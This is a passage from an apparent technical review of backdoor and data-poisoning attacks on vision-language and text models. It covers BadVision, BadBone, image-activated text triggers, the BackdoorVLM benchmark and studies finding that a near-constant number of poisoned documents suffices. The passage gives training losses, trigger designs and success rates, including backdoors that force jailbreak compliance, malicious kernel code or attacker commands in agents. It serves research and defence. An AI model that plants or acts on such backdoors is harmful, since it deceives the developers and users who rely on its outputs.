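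The attacker first chooses a target image $I^*$, such as a cat lying on a rug. The trigger is a single faint noise pattern that can be added to any photograph. When it is present, the encoder should return almost the same vectors as it would for the cat. Let $v_0$ be the original encoder, $v$ the altered one and $\hat I_i$ the photograph $I_i$ with the trigger. Two of the terms in the training loss are

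$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\big(v(\hat I_i),\, v_0(I^*)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\big(v(I_i),\, v_0(I_i)\big).$$

Minimising the first moves the embeddings of triggered photographs towards the target. Minimising the second keeps the embeddings of clean photographs close to their original values, so a connector trained on the original encoder should still work with the altered one.

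Liu and Zhang optimise the noise pattern on the original encoder before retraining it. This moves the embeddings of triggered photographs part of the way towards the target, so the weights have to change less. Retraining an encoder this way tends to make it oversensitive, so that other noise patterns can also push many different photographs towards similar embeddings, which a scanner can detect. To counter this, they add a third term to the loss that trains the altered encoder to respond to such patterns as the original would.

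In *VL-Trojan*, the connector had to learn from poisoned examples that an unusual embedding meant "banana". BadVision doesn't require this training, because the connector already converts the vectors for a cat into a form that the language model can describe. The developer's tuning data can therefore be entirely clean, and tuning that improves the model's descriptions may also make its descriptions of the target image more convincing.

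### What LLaVA then describes

Liu and Zhang tested altered encoders in LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. When the target was the Mona Lisa, LLaVA described photographs of a bus, an aeroplane and a crowd in a tent, each containing the trigger, as a painting of a smiling woman in a museum. Without the trigger, it described the same photographs normally.

TrojVLM inserts fixed text, but BadVision changes the image information behind every answer, so follow-up answers fit the false picture too. In one example, LLaVA was shown a photograph of vehicles stopped at a red light and asked whether it was safe to keep driving. It answered yes and described a car on a tree-lined road. Anyone looking at the photograph would notice the mistake, so the attack is most dangerous where software acts on the answer and nobody checks the image.

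Liu and Zhang counted an attack as successful if the caption mentioned the main content of the target image. They compared BadVision with BadEncoder, an earlier attack designed for image classification, and with a noise pattern optimised against an unaltered encoder. The table gives the range of success rates over five datasets.

| Model and encoder | Noise on the unaltered encoder | BadEncoder | BadVision |
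|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 with CLIP | 10–53% | 0–4% | 100% |
| MiniGPT-4 with EVA | 0–3% | 99–100% | 98–99% |

BadEncoder failed on CLIP because it ruined the encoder. LLaVA's score for captioning clean COCO photographs dropped from 91.2 to 3.5. With BadVision, the average cosine similarity between triggered COCO photographs and the target was 0.850, compared with 0.286 for the original encoder. The embeddings of clean photographs had a cosine similarity of 0.952 with those from the original encoder.

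BadVision's trigger starts out as adversarial noise, and a similar pattern fooled LLaVA with a clean encoder up to 53% of the time. This makes it harder to recognise a backdoor by testing a suspicious image on a clean copy of the model, because an image that sometimes fools the clean copy could still contain a trigger.

| Test of LLaVA-1.5 | Original encoder | BadVision, no trigger | BadVision, with trigger |
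|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, COCO | 91.2 | 86.6 | 1.6 |
| Captions, Flickr30K | 71.8 | 67.1 | 0.6 |
| Questions, GQA | 62.3 | 61.7 | 34.4 |
| Questions, VQAv2 | 78.5 | 78.4 | 35.1 |

On clean inputs, question-answering performance barely changed, but caption scores fell by nearly 5 points, more than with TrojVLM or VLOOD. An owner who knew what score to expect might notice the drop. The triggered model still answered about 35% of questions correctly, mainly because many were yes-or-no questions. It got 54% of those right, little better than guessing, and only 14.7% of the open-ended ones.

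Liu and Zhang also built a version that has no target image and instead pushes triggered embeddings away from their normal positions. The trigger reduced LLaVA's VQAv2 score from 77.6 to 0.5, far below what guessing would score, because the model often produced meaningless text instead of an answer.

Because developers reuse encoders, one altered copy can compromise many models. The altered encoder that Liu and Zhang tested in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA also had a 100% attack success rate in the 13-billion-parameter version, with no further backdoor training. ImgTrojan, which poisons the instruction-tuning data, needed separate training for each size and succeeded 86.3% of the time on the smaller model and 65.7% on the larger.

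### Whether further training removes it

Liu and Zhang unfroze the altered CLIP encoder and fine-tuned it on 30,000 clean Flickr images, but this did not remove the backdoor. The attack still succeeded 94.2% of the time on average over three datasets, and the cosine similarity between triggered images and the target fell only from 0.85 to 0.79. Fine-tuning on clean examples had also failed to remove the backdoors that Xu and colleagues planted in text-only models.

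This was a fairly light test, with three passes over one collection of everyday photographs. Qwen3-VL's developers update the encoder through most of pretraining, on much larger and more varied data. Liu and Zhang's result does not show whether BadVision would survive such training.

The trigger may be more fragile than the backdoor. Liu and Zhang acknowledge that images are often transformed as they spread online, and that this can destroy the noise pattern. Their success rates therefore apply to images that reach the model intact. An attacker who uploads a file directly to the target system is more likely to deliver it intact than one who posts it on a website and waits for someone to copy it.

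### What poisoned pretraining data can do to an encoder

An attacker who can only add examples to an encoder's training data has much less control over its embeddings. Liu and Zhang tried two such attacks on CLIP, and neither raised the average cosine similarity with the target image by more than about 0.03. They argue that captions leave out most of a picture's details, so the encoder learns to link the trigger to a general label rather than a particular scene. To make LLaVA describe a chosen image in detail, the attacker has to train the encoder directly and then persuade people to use it.

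Training data can still give an encoder a cruder backdoor, even by accident. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) reports a likely case in a public model from OpenCLIP, an open project that releases CLIP-type models. The researchers suspected that a picture of a birthday cake in a popular web dataset had become a trigger. They used an optimisation method to recover a trigger pattern from the OpenCLIP model, and the pattern succeeded on 98.92% of ImageNet test images. On a CLIP model they had trained themselves, the rate was 92.38%.

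There is no sign that anyone planted this trigger deliberately. The success rate alone does not prove there is a backdoor, because optimisation can find adversarial patterns in clean models too. The test measured only how CLIP matched images to class names, not what a vision-language model built on the encoder would write. Still, the result suggests that an encoder can have a backdoor even if its publisher is honest and the download is genuine.

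### A backdoor that appears only after adaptation

A BadVision encoder responds to its trigger from the day the attacker publishes it, so a user who happened to try the right pattern could discover the backdoor before building anything with it. In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) designed a backdoor that stays dormant until the user adapts the model. They tested it only on image classification, and not on any vision-language model.

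Their attack targets visual prompt learning, a cheap way to give a frozen image classifier a new task. Suppose a classifier recognises the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, and a developer wants it to recognise ten types of land in satellite photographs. The developer assigns each type of land to one of the existing classes, then learns a border of pixels that goes around every photograph. If $g_\phi$ adds the border and $f_\theta$ is the frozen classifier, training looks for

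$$\max_{\phi}\ \log p\big(y \mid f_\theta(g_\phi(I))\big).$$

Only the border's parameters $\phi$ change. The attacker, who supplies $f_\theta$, prepares for this by alternating between two steps. In one, the attacker imitates the victim and learns a border on similar data. In the other, the attacker keeps that border fixed and retrains the classifier with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{trigger}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pretraining}}.$$

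The first term trains the classifier to assign the attacker's class to images with both the border and the trigger. The second trains it to classify images with only the border correctly, and the third preserves accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Because the trigger always appears with a border during this retraining, the border becomes a second part of the trigger, one that the victim unknowingly supplies.

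Yang and colleagues tested a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on three new tasks:

| Task | Success with the clean classifier | Success with BadBone | Clean accuracy with the clean classifier | Clean accuracy with BadBone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 12.4% | 98.7% | 51.6% | 91.0% |
| House numbers | 23.0% | 99.2% | 57.9% | 93.2% |
| Satellite photographs | 10.7% | 96.9% | 75.7% | 95.5% |

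The compromised classifier was much better at the victim's task because the attacker had already trained it on similar data. A victim comparing several downloads might well choose it for that reason. One warning sign was that its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.2% to about 72%.

In one test before adaptation, the compromised classifier assigned 0.10% of triggered ImageNet pictures to the attacker's class. The clean classifier had the same rate, which is what chance would produce with 1,000 classes. The rest of the evidence for dormancy is less convincing. Yang and colleagues report that the clean and compromised ResNet-50 models both misclassified 24.16% of triggered ImageNet pictures. But the compromised model misclassified about 28% of pictures without a trigger, which would mean that the trigger made it more accurate.

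The attacker doesn't need the victim's data but does need a rough idea of the task. When Yang and colleagues prepared the backdoor using a different collection of everyday photographs, the attack on the object task succeeded 97.6% of the time on a smaller ResNet. When they used pictures of faces, it succeeded 79.3% of the time, but the adapted model's accuracy on ten kinds of object was only 11.5%, barely above chance, so a victim would probably discard it. The attack also depends on the victim choosing prompt learning and following the provider's recommended assignment of classes, as Help Net Security points out in *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*.

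Yang and colleagues expect the method to work on CLIP's image encoder too, but they left that to future work. Even if it does, training a connector, the usual way to build a vision-language model, would not activate the backdoor. The connector receives the frozen encoder's output, so training it can't activate anything inside the encoder, whereas a border changes the encoder's input and so affects everything the encoder computes. A dormant backdoor in LLaVA's encoder would need some other condition to become active, such as a developer adding a learned border or fine-tuning the encoder.

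### Activating a text backdoor with an image

The compromised component can also be the language model. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Under the Skin* that an image can sometimes activate a backdoor planted entirely through text, even though the vision encoder is unaltered.

This is possible because models like LLaVA put image vectors and word embeddings into a single sequence. Suppose a language model has a backdoor that a certain word activates. The model never receives the word itself, only its embedding $\tau$. If one of the image vectors is very close to $\tau$, the language model may react as though the user had typed the word. The attacker therefore looks for a small change $\delta$ to the picture such that, for some position $i$,

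$$\big[c(v(I+\delta))\big]_i \approx \tau,$$

where $v$ is the vision encoder and $c$ the connector. The user's question can remain completely ordinary. This would suit an attacker who can supply a picture, for example on a web page, but can't change what the user types.

The method makes strong assumptions about the attacker, who must know the original text trigger and what it does, and must have the model's full weights to calculate how each pixel affects the image vectors. This would probably be the person who planted the backdoor or someone working with them. Anyone with the full weights can also try to make an ordinary adversarial image, which needs no backdoor, so the method's practical value depends on how much easier the backdoor makes it to find an image that works.

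### Does the language model react?

Wang and colleagues planted text backdoors in 13 models that use a shared sequence and in one that does not, Llama 3.2. They trained with LoRA on text-only data, half of it poisoned, and left the vision encoders unchanged. In their largest set of tests, they replaced a tenth of the image vectors with embeddings of the trigger instead of altering pictures. These tests show how the language model reacts to such vectors, but not whether a real picture could produce them.

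The table shows results for backdoors that make the model refuse to answer, tested with a request to describe an ordinary photograph. One type used a single word as its trigger and the other a short phrase. When given as text, both triggers worked at least 99% of the time on every model listed.

| Model | Word backdoor, no trigger | Word trigger among image vectors | Phrase backdoor, no trigger | Phrase trigger among image vectors |
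|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral 7B | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna 7B | 1% | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna 13B | 71.5% | 99.5% | 58.5% | 1.5% |
| InternVL-3 1B | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| InternVL-3 2B | 24.5% | 100% | 0% | 89.5% |
| InternVL-3 8B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 39.5% |
| InternVL-3 14B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2-VL 2B | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 100% | 100% | 89% | 100% |
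| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 82% | 100% | 10.5% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 7% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0% | 100% | 0% | 2% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the single-word trigger, the refusal rate rose from 7% or less to 100% in five models, which is clear evidence that a text backdoor can respond to a vector in an image position. Replacing a single vector was often enough to cause a refusal, with Gemma 3 4B refusing 99% of the time and LLaVA-1.6-Mistral 56%.

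Several other rows provide little evidence about the attack, because the models often refused without any trigger. Three of the models refused every time when they had the word backdoor. These refusals may be a side effect of tuning the models only on text, with refusals in half of the examples. Such a backdoor would also be easy to notice, since the model would be useless for describing photographs.

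Wang and colleagues propose that the content of a trigger embedding matters much more than its position. The phrase backdoor is hard to reconcile with this, because its trigger had almost no effect when placed among the image vectors in both 7-billion-parameter LLaVA models and both Gemma models. During tuning, the phrase always came at the start of the prompt, while the single-word trigger appeared at random positions. Some models may therefore have learned to respond to the phrase only at the start of the prompt, although Qwen2-VL 2B and InternVL-3 2B also responded to it among the image vectors.

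*Under the Skin* also reports that using an image can raise the success rate by up to 330%. This figure seems to come from Gemma 3 4B with a backdoor that produces insults. The text trigger worked only 18.5% of the time, and ten trigger vectors in the image raised the rate to 80%. The percentage increase is large mainly because the text trigger was so weak.

### Can a real picture produce the vector?

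In a smaller experiment, Wang and colleagues searched for actual altered pictures, using eight backdoored models and 100 COCO photographs per model. They compared their own method with a general one. Theirs uses only the vision encoder and connector, and alters a photograph to bring its embedding close to the trigger's. The general method uses the whole model and alters the photograph to produce the attacker's output directly, much like a search for an ordinary adversarial image.

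| Model | Backdoor output | Photographs solved by their method | Photographs solved by the general method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna 13B | refusal | 100 | 100 |
| InternVL-3 2B | refusal | 83 | 24 |
| InternVL-3 1B | insult | 48 | 71 |
| InternVL-3 8B | refusal | 4 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | refusal | 4 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | insult | 0 | 0 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral 7B | insult | 0 | 0 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna 7B | insult | 0 | 0 |

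These results are much weaker than those from replacing vectors directly. In LLaVA-1.6-Mistral, for example, inserting the trigger's embedding among the image vectors produced the insult every time, but neither method found a picture that did so within the 500-step limit. The search could not make the unaltered encoder produce the necessary vector. Real pictures may produce vectors in only part of the embedding space, and the embeddings of some words may lie outside it.

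The main advantage of their method is that it takes less computation. Each step of the search on the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA took about 11 trillion operations, compared with 233 trillion for the general method. But both methods succeeded on every photograph with that model, so the result does not show that the backdoor made the search possible. Running the general method on a copy without the backdoor would help show whether it did, but Wang and colleagues do not report such a test.

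Llama 3.2 uses cross-attention, as Flamingo does, so its image vectors do not enter the sequence of word embeddings. The image never activated its backdoors, even when Wang and colleagues replaced 90% of the image vectors with word embeddings. They suggest cross-attention as a possible defence, but the result comes from one model. There was also little reason to expect word embeddings to keep their usual meaning in place of image features. An image might still activate the backdoor through vectors designed for the cross-attention layers.

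The experiments also began with finished vision-language models. In a real supply-chain attack, the backdoor might already be in the language model before a developer connects it to an image encoder. LLaVA's instruction tuning would then update the compromised weights and might weaken the backdoor. BLIP-2 could be more exposed, since its language model stays frozen and receives the Q-Former's vectors as part of its input, but Wang and colleagues did not test it.

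### How easily a compromised part could spread

Digital Trends reported in July 2026 that Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, had made an open-weight model write insecure code by fine-tuning it on ten poisoned examples. The code contained a flaw that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's computer. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100. The article calls the result a backdoor but describes no trigger, so the attack may be closer to AutoPoison, which changes a model's answers without needing a trigger.

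*The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a demonstration by the security company AISLE, planted a backdoor in five open-weight models with different architectures, using one LoRA adapter per model. When asked to change a Linux kernel file, the models always added potentially malicious code, but they worked normally on every other task tested. The trigger was the task itself, so there was no odd word or pattern for a user to notice.

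Paxton-Fear found larger models easier to compromise, but Anthropic found that a fixed number of poisoned documents worked about equally well on text models of every size it tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. A larger model is therefore not necessarily safer, even if poisoned documents make up a much smaller share of its training set.

All three demonstrations used models that handle only text or code. They are relevant to vision-language models because developers build those models on open-weight language models, but they don't show that an attacker could compromise a vision encoder with as few resources. BadVision took eight hours of computation, which most attackers could still manage.

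Distribution is probably the harder part, since many developers download CLIP from OpenAI or from a well-known copy. Comparing the weights with the official version would expose a BadVision encoder presented as the original, but not one offered as an improved version, for example for medical scans. BadBone shows how such an offer could succeed, since its compromised classifier was better at the victim's task.

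### Evidence of attacks outside research

No one appears to have publicly documented a malicious use of a backdoored vision-language model against real users. BadVision, BadBone and the attacks in *Under the Skin* are laboratory demonstrations, and Help Net Security writes that security researchers have no record of BadBone in deployed systems. The closest known case in a released vision encoder is the OpenCLIP model, whose apparent backdoor was accidental.

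Malicious files are a better-documented problem. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a study by the software security company JFrog that found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The figure shows that attackers use model repositories, but it does not include learned backdoors. A scanner can look for malicious instructions in a model file, but a learned backdoor consists only of numbers in the weights, so a file that contains one can still pass the scan. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes early work on a scanner for these backdoors in open-weight language models.

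The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none exist. Even when someone uses the trigger, the result may look like an ordinary error. Vision-language models already describe objects that aren't there, so a user who receives one false caption has little reason to suspect an attack.

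## Late 2025: which part and which input carry the backdoor

The attacks described so far are hard to compare because each research group chose its own model, data, poisoning rate and set of trained parts. In late 2025, *BackdoorVLM* tested twelve of them with one procedure on two models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The results show which half of a bimodal trigger, image or text, activates the backdoor, and how much the attacks depend on which parts of the model the developer freezes.

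### One procedure for twelve attacks

The clean training set has 20,000 examples, a mixture of captions, short questions with answers, and longer dialogues about photographs. The researchers added 200 poisoned examples for a poisoning rate of about 1%, or 1,000 for about 5%. By default they froze the vision encoder and trained the projector and the whole language model, whereas *VL-Trojan* trained only the connector.

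Three of the attacks put the trigger in the text, five put it in the image and four use both. The researchers tried to produce five kinds of behaviour:

- **Forced refusal:** the model answers any request with a fixed refusal.
- **Added text:** it answers normally, then appends a fixed sentence.
- **Jailbreak:** it complies with a harmful request that it should refuse.
- **Concept substitution:** it calls a car a banana in an otherwise ordinary answer.
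- **Perceptual hijack:** it describes the Mona Lisa, whatever the photograph shows.

The researchers scored all five by matching words in the output. They counted a jailbreak as successful if the answer opened with a certain phrase of agreement, so the score measures whether the model agreed to the request, not how harmful its answer was.

### What 200 poisoned examples can do

The table gives success rates at about 1% poisoning, with LLaVA first and Qwen second.

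| Trigger | Forced refusal | Added text | Jailbreak | Concept substitution | Perceptual hijack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word in the instruction | 100.0 / 99.9 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 99.7 / 100.0 | 73.0 / 77.5 | 98.4 / 99.0 |
| A sentence in the instruction | 100.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 99.6 | 99.9 / 100.0 | 53.1 / 18.2 | 99.7 / 99.6 |
| Small patch in the image | 0.0 / 5.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 32.3 / 37.2 | 17.1 / 19.9 | 0.6 / 3.0 |
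| Wave pattern over the image | 0.0 / 14.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 31.0 / 34.6 | 25.1 / 23.4 | 8.6 / 4.5 |
| Faint second picture over the image | 97.3 / 64.3 | 93.5 / 29.9 | 95.4 / 69.0 | 70.2 / 36.3 | 93.8 / 72.2 |
| One particular image as the trigger | 99.9 / 94.9 | – | 99.7 / 100.0 | – | 98.9 / 79.1 |
| Word plus small patch | 100.0 / 100.0 | 99.2 / 99.9 | 99.9 / 99.6 | 77.5 / 38.8 | 98.7 / 98.5 |
| VL-Trojan (optimised patch plus text) | 100.0 / 100.0 | 99.9 / 100.0 | 99.9 / 100.0 | 68.3 / 55.9 | 98.6 / 98.1 |

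Text triggers worked almost every time, except in concept substitution. They even produced the perceptual hijack, although the encoder was frozen and still passed on the real photograph. The language model had learned to describe a painting when it read a certain word. A user would see much the same false description as with BadVision, but the fault is in a different part of the model.

Image triggers varied far more in how well they worked. The researchers suggest that the faint picture and the whole-image trigger did well because they change a large area. But the wave pattern also covers the whole image and mostly failed, which they attribute to the models' robustness to this kind of pattern. The size of the changed area is therefore at best part of the explanation.

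Ordinary scores did not reveal the attacks. Question-answering scores fell from 76.7 to about 75.2 on LLaVA and from 83.1 to about 81.7 on Qwen, whether or not the attack succeeded, so the drop probably comes from the tuning itself.

The patch's scores look odd at first. It never forced a refusal on LLaVA, yet it scored 32.3% on jailbreaks. The training loss offers an explanation. Suppose the model can't distinguish $k$ poisoned examples from $m$ clean ones, and let $p$ be the probability it gives to the attacker's kind of response on all of them. The loss is

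$$-k\log p - m\log(1-p),$$

which is smallest when $p = k/(k+m)$. For forced refusals there are 200 poisoned examples against 20,000 normal ones, so $p$ is about 1% and the model nearly always answers normally. For jailbreaks, the researchers also trained the model to refuse each harmful request when the trigger was absent. Among harmful requests, $k$ and $m$ are then about equal and $p$ is about a half.

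If that is right, a model that can't detect the patch should sometimes comply without it too. LLaVA complied with 26.1% of harmful requests without the patch, compared with 0.0% for the model trained with a word trigger. Qwen complied with 15.4%, up from 7.5% before tuning. Concept substitution showed the same pattern, with LLaVA calling cars bananas 11.2% of the time without the patch.

### Why concept substitution is harder

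In *BackdoorVLM*, the success rate of text triggers in concept substitution ranged from 18.2% to 77.5%, although the paper describes them as nearly perfect for every kind of behaviour. VL-Trojan, which had made OpenFlamingo mention a banana in 99.8% of captions, reached only 68.3% on LLaVA and 55.9% on Qwen.

Although the two tasks look alike, the stock sentence about a banana in *VL-Trojan* is closer to a forced refusal than to the benchmark's task. In the benchmark, the model has to change only the object in its answer to a question about a car and get everything else right, despite also being trained on clean examples about cars that teach the opposite. The early banana result is therefore little evidence of whether an attacker could make a precise change to an otherwise accurate answer.

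Adding more poisoned examples helped only moderately. With the patch as the trigger, 1,000 poisoned examples and every part of the model being trained, substitution still failed almost a quarter of the time. Shadowcast, an attack that optimises training images to resemble a different concept, scored 0% on both models. It was designed for related concepts, unlike the car and banana used here.

### Which half of a bimodal trigger works

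An attacker using a two-part trigger may want the backdoor to respond only when both parts are present, so that users are less likely to set it off by accident. In the benchmark's default training, the text part alone was usually enough. In LLaVA, a word and a patch together triggered refusals 100% of the time, as did the word alone, while the patch alone never did.

The image half contributed more when the behaviour concerned the picture's content. For concept substitution on LLaVA, MABA\* (the bimodal version of MABA) scored 47.7% with text alone, 8.3% with the image alone and 62.5% with both. The combined score is higher than the sum of the separate scores (56.0%), so the model had linked the two halves to some extent. On Qwen, adding the image raised MABA\*'s success in perceptual hijack from 86.8% to 96.2%.

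The researchers conclude that the models give more weight to instructions than to images. A simpler explanation doesn't require a general preference for text. Suppose the text half adds a signal of size $x_t$ to the model's input and the image half adds one of size $x_v$. In the linear classifier that Wan and colleagues used, each poisoned example then increases the two weights in proportion to $(1-p)\,x_t$ and $(1-p)\,x_v$, where $p$ is the probability of the attacker's response. Each half's effect on the score is its weight times its signal, so the two effects grow in the ratio $x_t^2 : x_v^2$. If the text signal is ten times as strong, its effect is a hundred times as large. By the time the text half adds 5 points to the score, the image half adds only 0.05. The factor $(1-p)$ is then close to zero, so further training barely increases the image weight.

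This fits the results of longer training. The word and patch together worked nearly every time after one pass over the data, while the patch alone still did almost nothing after five passes.

They also tried to force the model to use both halves of the trigger by adding two counterexamples for each poisoned example. Each counterexample had only one half of the trigger and the normal answer. The table gives success rates before and after this change.

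| Attack, behaviour and model | Text alone, before | Both halves, before | Text alone, after | Both halves, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-Trojan, refusal, LLaVA | 100.0% | 100.0% | 9.3% | 98.8% |
| Word plus patch, refusal, LLaVA | 100.0% | 100.0% | 79.1% | 81.7% |
| Word plus patch, refusal, Qwen | 99.8% | 100.0% | 9.8% | 93.6% |
| Word plus patch, jailbreak, LLaVA | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.7% | 24.0% |
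| MABA\*, jailbreak, LLaVA | 99.9% | 99.9% | 3.1% | 97.6% |

*BackdoorVLM* concludes from these results that text still dominates, because text alone usually triggers the backdoor more often than the image alone. But a rate of 9.3% for text alone and 98.8% for both together is close to what an attacker would want from a two-part trigger. The clear failures come from the plain patch on LLaVA, where the rates with and without the patch are nearly equal. The model apparently couldn't detect the patch well enough to tell the two cases apart. VL-Trojan's optimised patch doesn't have this problem.

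So text dominance may be partly a result of pairing words with weak image triggers. A better test would combine a word with the faint second picture, which worked well alone on LLaVA, but the benchmark doesn't include that combination. *When One Modality Rules Them All* (2026) found the same imbalance in diffusion models, which generate images rather than text. Whenever the image trigger succeeded, the text trigger did too. But in those experiments too, the image trigger was usually ineffective alone.

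### Which part of the model learns it

The researchers next raised the poisoning rate to 5% and trained different parts of the model on the same small patch. The success rates are as follows.

| Parts in training | Forced refusal | Added text | Jailbreak | Concept substitution | Perceptual hijack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder only | 99.8% | 86.8% | 97.1% | 41.4% | 85.6% |
| Language model only | 99.6% | 91.6% | 97.1% | 64.0% | 45.7% |
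| Language model and projector | 99.3% | 95.5% | 97.1% | 64.8% | 59.5% |
| All parts | 99.9% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 77.1% | 98.4% |
| Language model and projector, with LoRA | 99.5% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 82.3% | 93.6% |

Any of these choices is enough for a backdoor that forces refusals. The first row is the most surprising, because the attacker's fixed sentence appears at the end of 86.8% of answers even though the language model is frozen. The encoder can't generate text, but its vectors enter the same sequence as the user's words, and training can evidently make them act like a hidden instruction.

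The choice of which part to train matters more when the behaviour concerns the picture. Perceptual hijack succeeded 85.6% of the time when only the encoder was trained and 45.7% when only the language model was. Replacing a whole scene is easier in the encoder, where the model forms its representation of the scene. Concept substitution succeeded more often when only the language model was trained (64.0%) than when only the encoder was (41.4%), perhaps because it requires changing one word and leaving the rest of the answer alone.

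Small differences in this table mean little. In another of the benchmark's experiments, with the same patch, rate and trained parts as the third row, the results differ from that row by up to 7 points (71.7% for concept substitution and 65.4% for perceptual hijack). LoRA's advantage over full tuning is larger than that, but the researchers note that each method needs its own training settings, so the low-rank matrices may not be the cause. It is safer to conclude only that LoRA offers no protection here.

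BadVision, which retrains only the encoder, scored 52.7% on perceptual hijack, although Liu and Zhang had reported at least 98%. The benchmark used the same image trigger for every attack in this comparison, so BadVision probably lost the noise pattern it depends on.

There is no run in which only the projector was in training, but the *ProjLens* experiments cover that case at a higher poisoning rate.

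Freezing the encoder therefore does not stop a text trigger even at 1%, and at 5% it does not stop a small patch from forcing refusals. It seems to make some attacks harder, since perceptual hijack succeeded 59.5% of the time with the encoder frozen and 98.4% when the whole model was trained. Freezing the language model does not protect a developer who trains the encoder.

It is less clear whether freezing the encoder caused the patch's complete failure at 1%. With the same parts frozen, increasing the poisoned examples from 200 (1%) to 1,000 (5%) raised forced refusals from 0% to 99.3%. The comparison by part covers only the 5% rate, where every row is close to 100%, so it can't show whether the choice of trained part matters at 1%. Training the encoder with only 200 poisoned examples would answer the question.

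### Why text alone had failed in early 2024

These results seem to contradict *VL-Trojan*, in which Liang and colleagues found that a text trigger alone succeeded about 1% of the time. They used about 58 poisoned examples, a short string of characters as the trigger, and an OpenFlamingo model whose language model was frozen. *BackdoorVLM* used 200 examples and trained the language model. Any of these differences could matter, and later experiments have tested some of them.

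Liang and colleagues compared different triggers in their study of restyled data, again training only OpenFlamingo's connector. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, doubling the length of a word-based trigger raised its success rate from 4.8% to 54.4%, and a short trigger made of rare symbols succeeded more than 99% of the time.

| Possible reason for the difference | Has anyone tested it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
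| More poisoned examples | Yes, on OpenFlamingo, but not with VL-Trojan's own text trigger alone | Most text triggers succeed at high rates |
| A longer or rarer trigger | Yes, with the model and rate held fixed | Large effect |
| Training the language model | Only in part | Not necessary, but it may help |
| LLaVA's shared sequence instead of cross-attention | No | Unknown |

The result above 99% shows that a connector can learn a text trigger without changing the language model. The test used about twice as many poisoned examples as the failed test in *VL-Trojan*, which supports Liang and colleagues' view that their text trigger failed because the poisoning rate was too low.

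Nobody has measured the added effect of training the language model, because *BackdoorVLM* used only an image patch when it compared the model's parts. In the same benchmark, the text half of the VL-Trojan trigger alone forced refusals 100% of the time, but this does not isolate that effect because both the number of examples and the trained parts had changed.

### 250 documents

All these studies describe the attack by its poisoning rate. A rate is a convenient measure only if the amount of poison an attacker needs grows with the dataset. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption on text-only models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of several sizes from scratch, giving the larger ones proportionally more text, and put 100,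 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to make the model write gibberish after a trigger.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents and failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the share needed fell by a factor of about 20.

Souly and colleagues found a similar result in fine-tuning, which is closer to visual instruction tuning. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German when the input contained a trigger, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. With all three datasets, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. That is at least 5% of the smallest dataset but less than 0.1% of the largest.

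For a similar experiment, in which Llama-3.1-8B learned to comply with harmful requests, they fitted a formula to the success rate. With $k$ poisoned examples in a dataset of $n$, it is

$$\text{success} \approx 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\,k}}.$$

To keep the success rate constant as $n$ rises from 1,000 to 100,000, $0.86^k$ has to fall to 3/5 of its value, the ratio of the logarithms of the two sizes, which takes only three or four more poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the data as well, so this one summarizes the range they tested and shouldn't be treated as a general law.

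The Llama experiment's design also limits what it can show, because every dataset, whatever its size, contained equal numbers of refused harmful requests and poisoned ones. Only the number of harmless examples grew, so poisoned examples always made up half of the harmful requests. The German experiment is more convincing on this point because every added example was a question with an English answer, which competed directly with the backdoor.

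The figure of 250 is not universal either. When Souly and colleagues lowered GPT-3.5's learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the weights, the number of examples needed rose from 20 to 90. They also measured the gibberish backdoor during pretraining, without the further training that a released model goes through.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, included that later training. They tried to make a 4-billion-parameter model run an attacker's command when it worked as an agent. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, the finished agent ran the command on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. With 200 times more poison, the figure was 20.0%. They did a single training run at each rate, but the results suggest that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs depends heavily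 on the behaviour and on how much clean training follows.

### Count or share in visual instruction tuning

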